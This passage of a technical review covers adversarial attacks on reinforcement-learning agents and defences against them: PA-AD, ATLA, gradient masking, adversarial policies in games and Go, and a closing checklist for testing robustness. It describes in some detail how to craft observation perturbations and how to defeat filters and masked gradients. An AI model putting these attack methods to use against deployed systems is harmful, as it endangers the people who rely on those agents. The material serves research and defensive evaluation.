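| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
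| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The agents trained on perturbed rollouts learned to walk, unlike the PPO agents in the 2020 study, so the earlier failure probably came from something in that study's setup. But the training still protected them poorly. On Hopper, the agent did better than ordinary PPO under the RS attack (1,219 versus 794) but worse under the learned adversary (291 versus 636).

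ATLA's lowest reward was higher than this baseline's on all four robots, so a stronger training attack helps. But without an LSTM or a penalty, ATLA did not beat SA-PPO on any of them. The paper's text says it did on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table contradicts this.

Memory did little for agents that trained without an adversary, and on Half-Cheetah the LSTM agent did worse than the ordinary one. Adding memory to ATLA raised the lowest reward on every robot, by about 1,000 on Walker2d and by 250 to 700 on the others. An agent apparently has to experience attacks before it learns to use its memory against them.

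Adding the robustness penalty raised the lowest reward most on Ant and Half-Cheetah, by about 3,000 and 2,300. On Walker2d, the lowest reward rose by only 20. Zhang and colleagues stress the size of Ant's observations, which have 111 readings, but Half-Cheetah's have only 17, the same as Walker2d's. The penalty may also have helped more on Ant and Half-Cheetah because the budget was larger there.

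On Hopper, SA-PPO, which uses the penalty alone, did not match ATLA's robustness at any weight tested, and its natural reward fell to 1,436 at the largest weight. The experiments did not include an agent with an LSTM and a penalty but no adversary, so it is unclear how much of the best agents' robustness comes from the adversary.

### A cheaper adversary

ATLA's adversary has to choose a change for every input value, and a stack of Atari frames has too many values for it to learn this by trial and error in a reasonable time. But an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, and a perturbation matters only through its effect on the agent's choice of action.

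Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts, in a method they call PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). The director is a network that learns by reinforcement learning how to change the agent's behaviour. The actor, which has nothing to do with the actor in DDPG, then computes a perturbation that produces this change. Against an agent that always takes its top action, the director picks a target action b and the actor searches for

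$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(b\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\ne b}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

In Pong, the director only has to learn when "up", "down" or "stay" would do the most damage over the rest of the game. The actor uses a single-step targeted attack, which needs no learning.

If the agent chooses its actions at random from a distribution, the director instead outputs a direction, with one number per action. These numbers add up to zero because the action probabilities must still add up to one. For example, (−0.5, −0.5, 1) shifts probability equally from the first two actions to the third. The actor pushes the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attacker always pushes as far as it can, so the director can find one by searching over directions alone. For robots, the director outputs a target movement, and the actor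 searches for readings that make the agent's movement as close to the target as possible.

The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best perturbation, which a gradient search may not do. PA-AD also needs the agent's weights, which ATLA's adversary does not need.

The table shows results against ordinary DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 episodes. "Best myopic" is the most damaging of four attacks that consider one step at a time, and "direct adversary" is the kind of adversary ATLA uses.

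| Game | Budget | No attack | Best myopic | Direct adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |

The Pong agent lost every point to perturbations of about a twentieth of one brightness step. With the same number of training steps, the direct adversary had barely learned to attack, although it might have improved with many more. Planning ahead made the attack much stronger than the best myopic one on RoadRunner and Alien, but only slightly stronger on Seaquest.

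On robot tasks, PA-AD reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward to 160 on Hopper, compared with 636 for the direct adversary, and to −2,580 on Ant, compared with −872. The direct adversary was stronger on Half-Cheetah, where it reduced the reward to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

Sun and colleagues also used PA-AD as the adversary in alternating training (PA-ATLA). The next table gives the lowest reward under five attacks, including those from both learned adversaries. For ATLA, it shows the version with an LSTM and a penalty.

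| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

ATLA's lowest score on Ant in earlier tests was 3,765, but PA-AD reduced it to 220, so those tests had greatly overestimated its worst-case score. PA-ATLA did best on all four robots. Its Hopper agent scored lower against the older direct adversary (1,529) than against PA-AD (2,521), which it had trained against.

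### Adversaries that apply forces or change actions

Training an agent together with a learned adversary predates ATLA. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced the idea for robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the adversary applies forces to the robot, for instance to Hopper's foot. They treat simulator errors as extra forces, so an agent that can withstand a hostile push should also cope with an unexpected mass or friction. The agent observes the resulting state correctly, so against a fixed adversary it faces an ordinary decision problem and doesn't need memory.

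Other methods perturb the agent's chosen action. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do this without training an adversary at all, because of the extra rollouts and computation it requires. They train a second critic that estimates the agent's return under the worst action changes δ, with the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)$$

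A robot has only a few joints, so searching for the worst δ takes far less work than training an adversary. The critic still accounts for later attacks, as the worst-case value in WocaR-RL does. The agent learns from a weighted mixture of this critic and an ordinary one. When the gradients from the two critics conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of each. Nie and colleagues report better robustness to changed actions without a loss of normal performance. Their method doesn't address false observations, where the attacker can change an action only through the agent's policy.

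### Cost, instability and excessive caution

Half of the rollouts in alternating training only train the adversary. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps on three of the four robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. They also had to tune the adversary separately for each robot and network, and the learning rates they chose for its policy ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. The extra training and tuning are harder to justify with DQN. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* compares its DQN agents only with penalty methods, because neither ATLA nor PA-ATLA has a DQN version.

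Alternating updates may also fail to settle. Suppose the agent controls a number x, the adversary controls y, and the agent's reward is xy. The stable solution is x = y = 0. But the agent raises x whenever y is positive, and the adversary lowers y whenever x is positive, so with small steps they can circle this point indefinitely. ATLA's Hopper agent with an LSTM and a penalty had a natural reward of 3,440 after 20% of training, 1,161 after 40% and 3,013 after 60%. Its reward under the RS attack fell from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end. Zhang and colleagues say that training reliably converged, but stopping at the wrong time would have produced a much worse agent.

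Recent work on adversaries that apply forces reports similar problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that training can be unstable even in simple tasks with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent and produce disturbances aggressive enough to destabilise training. Constraints from control theory can help, but they add computation and settings to tune.

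Even if training succeeds, the agent may become too cautious. The delivery robot should take the detour if someone can falsify its readings on the bridge. If real sensor errors are never as well timed as an adversary's, the detour needlessly loses 4 points on every trip. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume the developer has chosen a realistic set of perturbations. Its method aims to train an agent suited to realistic conditions even if the adversary can choose impossibly hard ones.

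Another way to avoid excessive caution is to adjust the adversary's strength during training, as Liu and colleagues do. In their formula, the adversary's share of the action grows when its proposed action is closer to the agent's than it has recently been and shrinks when it is further away, although their text describes the opposite. With their preferred setting, a Hopper agent scored 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 under an attack on its observations. They give no score for an ordinary agent under the same attack, so this is weak evidence that the method protects against false readings.

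### Several policies and attacks that persist over time

An agent can also keep several policies and switch between them. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Havens, Jiang and Sarkar in which a master agent detects an adversary and switches between a few sub-policies. This might help in the three-state environment, where "always stay" earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. An agent could start with "always stay" and switch to random choice if no reward arrived. Switching is a simple form of memory, but it works only if the agent can tell when its current policy is failing, which is difficult if rewards are rare or the damage appears many steps after the attack.

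Most of these methods let the perturbation change freely from one step to the next. An adversary could make a joint angle read 0.05 too high at one step and 0.05 too low at the next, whereas a badly calibrated sensor would probably read too high all the time. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains agents against attacks that are linked over time. Its method, GRAD, treats training as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains what the agent loses, and looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve much on its own.

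If the budget at each step stays the same, linking the perturbations over time only restricts the attacker, so an agent robust to every attack within that budget would already be safe. But real agents are robust mainly to attacks like those they encountered in training, which may not have included steady errors. Liang and colleagues report that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods on simulated robots, both when the perturbations were linked over time and when they were not.

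## Why robustness to one attack may not carry over to another

An agent that resists the attack it trained against can still fail under a different one. A new attack may find more damaging perturbations within the same budget, use a larger budget, or alter the observation in a way the budget doesn't cover. An attacker may also train against the defended agent and exploit any remaining weakness. Robustness in one of these cases is weak evidence of robustness in the others. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists generalisation among the field's main unsolved problems.

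### What training under one attack covers

Sun and colleagues point out that every attack on observations amounts to replacing the agent's policy with another one. If the attacker turns each state s into h(s), the agent behaves as if its policy were

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid h(s))$$

A budget therefore defines a set of policies that an attacker could impose on the agent, one for each permitted h. A robust agent has to earn a good return under all of them, but training under one attack exposes it only to the policies which that attack produces.

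For a single Atari observation, the permitted perturbations form a box with 2 to the power of 28,224 corners. FGSM normally picks one of these corners. Training on the resulting frame lowers the loss at that corner, but lowers it elsewhere in the box only to the extent that the network treats other perturbations similarly.

The attack also affects which states the agent gets to practise in. With adversary ν, training lowers the average loss

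$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi,\nu}}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

where ℓ(s) is the loss in state s and d gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. This share depends on both the policy and the adversary. Suppose a Pong agent spends one step in 10,000 with its paddle stuck in a corner. In batches of 32, a frame from that situation turns up about once in 312 updates, so a bad decision there barely affects the average. A new attack that drives the paddle into the corner in every rally would make the same decision cost the game.

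The states can shift even if the attack stays the same, because training changes the policy and the new policy leads to different situations.

### Stronger searches within the same budget

ATLA's Ant agent looked robust until PA-AD searched the same budget more effectively and found weaknesses that earlier tests had missed.

Gradient-based searches can also fail because the network's gradients are uninformative. The earlier Pong network ranks "down" first by 0.02 and switches to another action if every pixel moves by one brightness step in the worst direction. Suppose a developer adds a layer that rounds each pixel to the nearest whole brightness step. Ordinary frames pass through unchanged. But a tiny change to a pixel now has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the frame as it was. Shifting the pixels by a full step still changes the decision, so the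 network is as fragile as before. An attacker could find the right shift by computing the gradient without the rounding layer.

Training can produce a similar effect by accident. The loss on FGSM frames falls if the network's decisions become more stable, but it also falls if the gradient at the true frame starts to point in a harmless direction. The training loss alone doesn't show which has happened.

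Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found uninformative gradients in image classifiers. They trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another by reinforcement learning, where the network guesses a label and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Half of the guesses during training were random. The table shows both classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

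| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, and Square changes randomly chosen patches of the image without using gradients. The ordinary classifier did better against these two attacks than against PGD, so their budgets were apparently smaller. Scores are therefore comparable only within each row.

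Reinforcement learning appears to make the classifier eleven times as accurate when PGD is the only attack used. The advantage almost disappears under the other attacks. Perturbations that defeat the ordinary classifier also defeat the one trained by reinforcement learning, so PGD fails to find harmful perturbations that exist within the budget.

Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. On the ordinary classifier, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). On the other classifier, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid each other. Its gradients were also about six times smaller.

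A classifier trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training was more robust than one trained with adversarial training alone. It scored 36.3% under APGD, compared with 24.9%, and also did better under Square and transferred perturbations.

These classifiers make a single decision per image, so the study doesn't show that agents for games or robots have the same flaw. But it is a reason to re-examine the result for undefended A3C, which scored a perfect 21 on Pong under PGD at 3/255. A3C also learns from rewards for randomly chosen actions, so PGD may have failed for the same reason. Attacking that agent with perturbations computed on a DQN agent would be a simple way to check.

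An attack can also miss a weakness because it ignores part of the defence. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected an ordinary DQN driving agent without retraining it. They passed each observation through three filters and averaged the results. One adds random noise, one is a network that reconstructs normal observations, and one keeps only the main patterns in the data. On a simulated highway, FGSM reduced the agent's reward from 30.63 to 5.87. The filters raised it to 18.38 and cut the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09.

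However, Mohan and colleagues computed the FGSM perturbations on the agent without its filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the gradient computation, since two of them are differentiable and the attacker can average over the noise. The results therefore show that the filters protect against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but it is unclear how much protection would remain against one who does. Mohan and colleagues leave PGD and transferred attacks to future work.

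### Larger budgets

Training usually stops improving a decision once it is safe at the training budget. In the Pong example, SA-DQN's penalty has no further effect on a frame once "down" leads by 0.0335. If the network's sensitivity to the pixels stays the same, an attack with a budget of about 1.4/255 can then change the action, even though the agent resists every attack at 1/255.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* claims a guarantee for CAR-DQN only at the perturbation budget used in training. It calls guaranteeing robustness at a larger budget an important open problem. In practice, some protection extends to larger budgets. CAR-DQN did best at these budgets among the methods tested on Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL agents trained at 1/255 kept more than half of their RoadRunner score at 5/255.

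Training at the larger budget from the start can lower an agent's natural reward. A RADIAL agent trained at 5/255 scored 34,826 on RoadRunner under PGD at that budget, well above the 23,820 that Oikarinen and colleagues reported for their agent trained at 1/255. But it scored only 35,160 without an attack, while their agent scored 44,445 even under attack at 1/255. The two agents come from different papers, so other differences in training may contribute. CAR-DQN kept more of its natural reward when trained at larger budgets.

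Adversarial training can lose its benefit if the test attack is allowed large enough perturbations. Zou and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM perturbations of 3/255 per value, which have an overall length of at most 0.65 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Their PGD test allowed a length of 7, and the adversarially trained classifier scored 4.96%, no better than the ordinary one.

An agent may also remain vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions after adversarial training. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed the smallest perturbation that changed an agent's action in one frame. She then added a perturbation in the same direction to every frame of another episode, and to frames of a different game. The directions were often harmful there too, and agents trained for robustness shared some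 of them with ordinary agents.

A linear policy shows how one perturbation can work on many frames. Suppose the score of each action is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_a for action a. Adding a small multiple κ of the weights for some action b to a frame s gives

$$w_b \cdot (s + \kappa w_b) = w_b \cdot s + \kappa \lVert w_b \rVert^2$$

The perturbation raises the score of action b by the same amount in every frame. If b is a bad choice in many situations, this one perturbation does damage throughout the game, so an attacker could prepare it in advance on an ordinary agent. The result is consistent with an agent's resistance to perturbations limited to 1/255, because the search for the smallest perturbation did not have that limit.

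### Changes that the budget leaves out

A camera that moves slightly or a screen that becomes brighter can change many pixels by far more than ε. Korkmaz models a change in brightness and contrast as

$$\hat{s} = \alpha s + \beta$$

With α = 1.2 and β = 40, a pixel at brightness 150 goes to 220, which is 70 times the change that a budget of 1/255 allows. A small rotation can turn a dark pixel at the edge of the ball into a bright one. Both altered pictures still clearly show a person the same situation.

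In *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, a 2021 workshop paper, Korkmaz compared ordinary double DQN agents with SA-DQN agents under changes in rotation, brightness, contrast and image compression. She measured how much of the available score each agent lost:

$$I = \frac{\text{score without the change} - \text{score with the change}}{\text{score without the change} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

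The ordinary agents' scores fell less than those of the SA-DQN agents under many of these changes. The paper averages scores over ten episodes and plots them as curves without a table, so small differences are uncertain.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) extended the comparison to RADIAL and to further changes, including blurring, shifts and altered perspective. She again found that agents trained for robustness were more vulnerable than ordinarily trained agents to several kinds of change. SA-DQN and RADIAL both add a term to the loss rather than training on perturbed rollouts, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about perturbed-rollout training.

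Robust training worsened an existing weakness, since ordinary agents were already far from robust to these changes. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's score fell to 2 points when the picture was rotated by 1.4 degrees, and to 13 when it was shifted by one pixel in each direction. A change in brightness and contrast made the ordinary Pong agent lose every point.

A penalty for changes of 1/255 understandably wouldn't protect against rotation, but it is less clear why it would do harm. It may do harm when brightness changes because it discourages the network from using faint differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can erase, and encourages it to use the average brightness of larger areas. Making the whole picture brighter raises every average but leaves the differences between pixels the same. This explanation would not cover rotation, and the experiments do not test it.

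Korkmaz argues that the results call for a different definition of robustness. She used LPIPS to measure how different two images look. This score compares an image network's internal activations and roughly matches human judgement. On Pong, a 3-degree rotation had a distance of 0.10, while the adversarial perturbation she compared it with had a distance of 0.61. The rotation is the smaller change by this measure, yet a per-pixel limit would rule it out. However, her adversarial perturbations were not limited to 1/255, so the comparison doesn't show that rotation is less visible than the attacks these agents had trained against.

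A developer who expects deliberate attacks on the pixels may still accept the trade-off. If a robot's camera could be knocked out of place, ordinary training might be safer unless adversarial training also includes shifts in the camera's position.

### Weak strategies

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may fail under attack. Its network may misread the input, or its policy may be poorly suited to a world in which observations can be false. Their grid world isolates the second problem, because the agent there has no network, yet false positions still lead it into a trap repeatedly.

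Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari agents, which would explain why loss penalties work well for them. For agents whose weakness is in their strategy, they recommend training against an adversary.

Games between two players show strategic weakness most clearly, because the attacker can be the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots in contests such as kicking a ball past a goalkeeper. The attacker could only choose how the opponent's body moved and couldn't alter the victim's observations directly. Some opponents won by falling over or moving strangely, without seriously trying to play the game. In one contest, a victim that couldn't see the opponent's position did far better than one that could, so the opponent was winning mainly by affecting what the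 victim saw.

These victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves, which never behaved like this. When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against the strange opponent, it learned to beat that opponent. But a new opponent trained against the improved victim found another way to win.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) repeated this kind of test on programs that play Go better than any human. Earlier attackers had beaten such programs by luring them into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. The programs receive the exact position of every stone, so misperception does not cause the mistake. The paper tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained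 attackers beat all three.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle the versions they were trained on, but had not learned the general reason ring-shaped groups are in danger. This is discouraging for adversarial training because Go has fixed rules and a small board, and the programs were already extremely strong.

### Retrained attackers and neutral agents

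Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that don't take part in the victim's task. They added units that belong to neither side in the strategy game StarCraft II, and other cars in a driving simulator. These neutral agents learn to move in ways that harm the victim or delay its task. On four StarCraft maps, the agents reduced the victims' win rates from at least 95% to at most 10%.

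Peng and colleagues then tried several defences. The table shows the victim's win rates in StarCraft.

| Defence | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, before retraining | 95% | 0% |
| Retraining against fixed attackers | 35% | 80% |
| None, one-against-one map | 100% | 4% |
| CAMP, same map | 100% | 6% |
| PATROL, same map | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after the attackers retrained | 98% | 38% |

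Simple retraining worked against the attackers the victim had trained with, but the victim lost most of its ability to play without them. It had presumably adapted to situations that arise only when the attackers are present. The paper reports that this retraining didn't converge, and its text and table name different maps, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

CAMP had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because it defends against altered observations, and the neutral units really are where the victim sees them. PATROL, which treats training as a game between a victim and an attacker, worked well until the attackers retrained. The victim's win rate then fell from 82% to 38%, but Peng and colleagues also changed the number of attackers in that test, so retraining may not account for the whole drop. Even at 38%, the victim won far more often than the undefended victim had against the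 original attacker.

### When robustness does carry over

Kos and Song's Pong agents, retrained on FGSM perturbations of one size, also resisted FGSM perturbations of other sizes. This is a fairly easy kind of transfer because the attack and the game stayed the same.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) ran a harder test in *ASGARD*, training a simulated quadcopter to fly between waypoints while an attacker altered the controller's commands on their way to the motors. The four commands are pitch for forward movement, roll for sideways movement, thrust for height, and gain for overall speed. The attacks change actions but leave observations accurate.

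ASGARD places a small network, the monitor, between the controller and the motors. The monitor receives the possibly corrupted command, a prediction of the drone's next position, and a summary of the drone's last 80 time steps, and outputs a corrected command. During training, the monitor learns from the true command, so it can learn both to repair corrupted commands and to leave uncorrupted ones unchanged.

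Salehi and Pattabiraman trained the system on attacks against one command and tested it on attacks against the other three. They compared it with ARMOR, an earlier defence. The table shows the share of missions completed. It also includes scores for a plain controller and for ASGARD from the study's main comparison, where ASGARD's training apparently included every kind of attack.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD | ASGARD, all attacks in training |
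|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% | 18% | 80% | 94% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% | 50% | 60% | 97% |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% | 16% | 44% | 95% |
| Gain | Roll | 19% | 14% | 81% | 94% |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% | 64% | 96% | 97% |

After training on pitch attacks, ASGARD completed 77% of missions on average, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training on gain attacks, ASGARD completed 74%, compared with 31% for ARMOR. ASGARD sometimes did almost as well under a new attack as when it had trained on that attack. But when trained on pitch, it handled thrust attacks no better than the plain controller did, and when trained on gain, it completed fewer than half of its missions under pitch attacks.

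The monitor probably explains much of the transfer. Whichever command an attacker alters, the drone moves differently from what the controller expected, and the monitor can use that difference to correct the command. ARMOR has no such correction and is meant for false sensor readings, so the comparison favours ASGARD. ARMOR's averages are close to the plain controller's, which suggests that exposure to one kind of attack did little by itself to improve its performance.

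The attacks also followed fixed patterns, with changes drawn from set ranges. ASGARD completed every mission under a roll attack that grew gradually, but no attacker was trained against the monitor. The victims in Gleave and colleagues' study and the Go programs also did well against the attacks they had already faced, and failed only when a new attacker could learn from their behaviour. The drone results are good evidence that a defence can carry over between similar faults, but they don't show whether it would hold against an attacker that adapts.

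### What a convincing test must include

A claim that an agent is robust within a perturbation budget should be tested with several attacks, including PGD with many steps, an attack that takes future reward into account, such as RS, and a learned adversary. The agent's score is its lowest average score under any of these attacks. Each attack should target everything between the raw observation and the action, including any filters or memory. If part of the defence is random, the attacker should average over that randomness when computing gradients.

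The developer also has to check that the gradients are informative. Two warning signs are FGSM doing more damage than PGD, and perturbations from another agent doing more damage than ones computed on the agent itself. The developer can also raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole picture. If the agent still plays well then, the attack isn't working, because no agent that depends on its observations should be able to. The attacks that Zou and colleagues used, which combine direct, transferred and gradient-free searches, are a reasonable starting point, though Square would need to be adapted to reduce an agent's total reward.

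Testing at a single perturbation budget can miss both gradual decline and sudden collapse, so results should cover several budgets above and below the one used in training. If the agent is meant for use outside a simulator, the tests should also include changes such as brightness, rotation and steady sensor errors. Each kind of change should have its own column of scores, since an agent may improve on one while getting worse on another.

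The most demanding test is to freeze the finished agent and train new attackers against it. The developer should report how long each attacker trained and whether it was still improving when training ended. Training attackers in the same way against an undefended agent shows whether they can learn at all. If the attackers are other players or vehicles, the developer should also vary how many there are.

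Picking the strongest of many attackers by the agent's measured score tends to overstate how strong that attacker is. Suppose 100 attackers are equally good, and the agent's score against each is averaged over 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 700. Each average then has a standard error of about 99, and the lowest of the 100 will typically fall about 250 points below the true average by chance. Testing the chosen attacker again on new episodes removes this bias.

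Finally, the comparison needs two controls. An ordinary agent with the same network and amount of training shows how much robustness exists without adversarial training, and an agent trained on random noise of the same size shows whether the adversarial part of the training helped. Each method also needs several training runs, reported with the spread of results and the natural reward.
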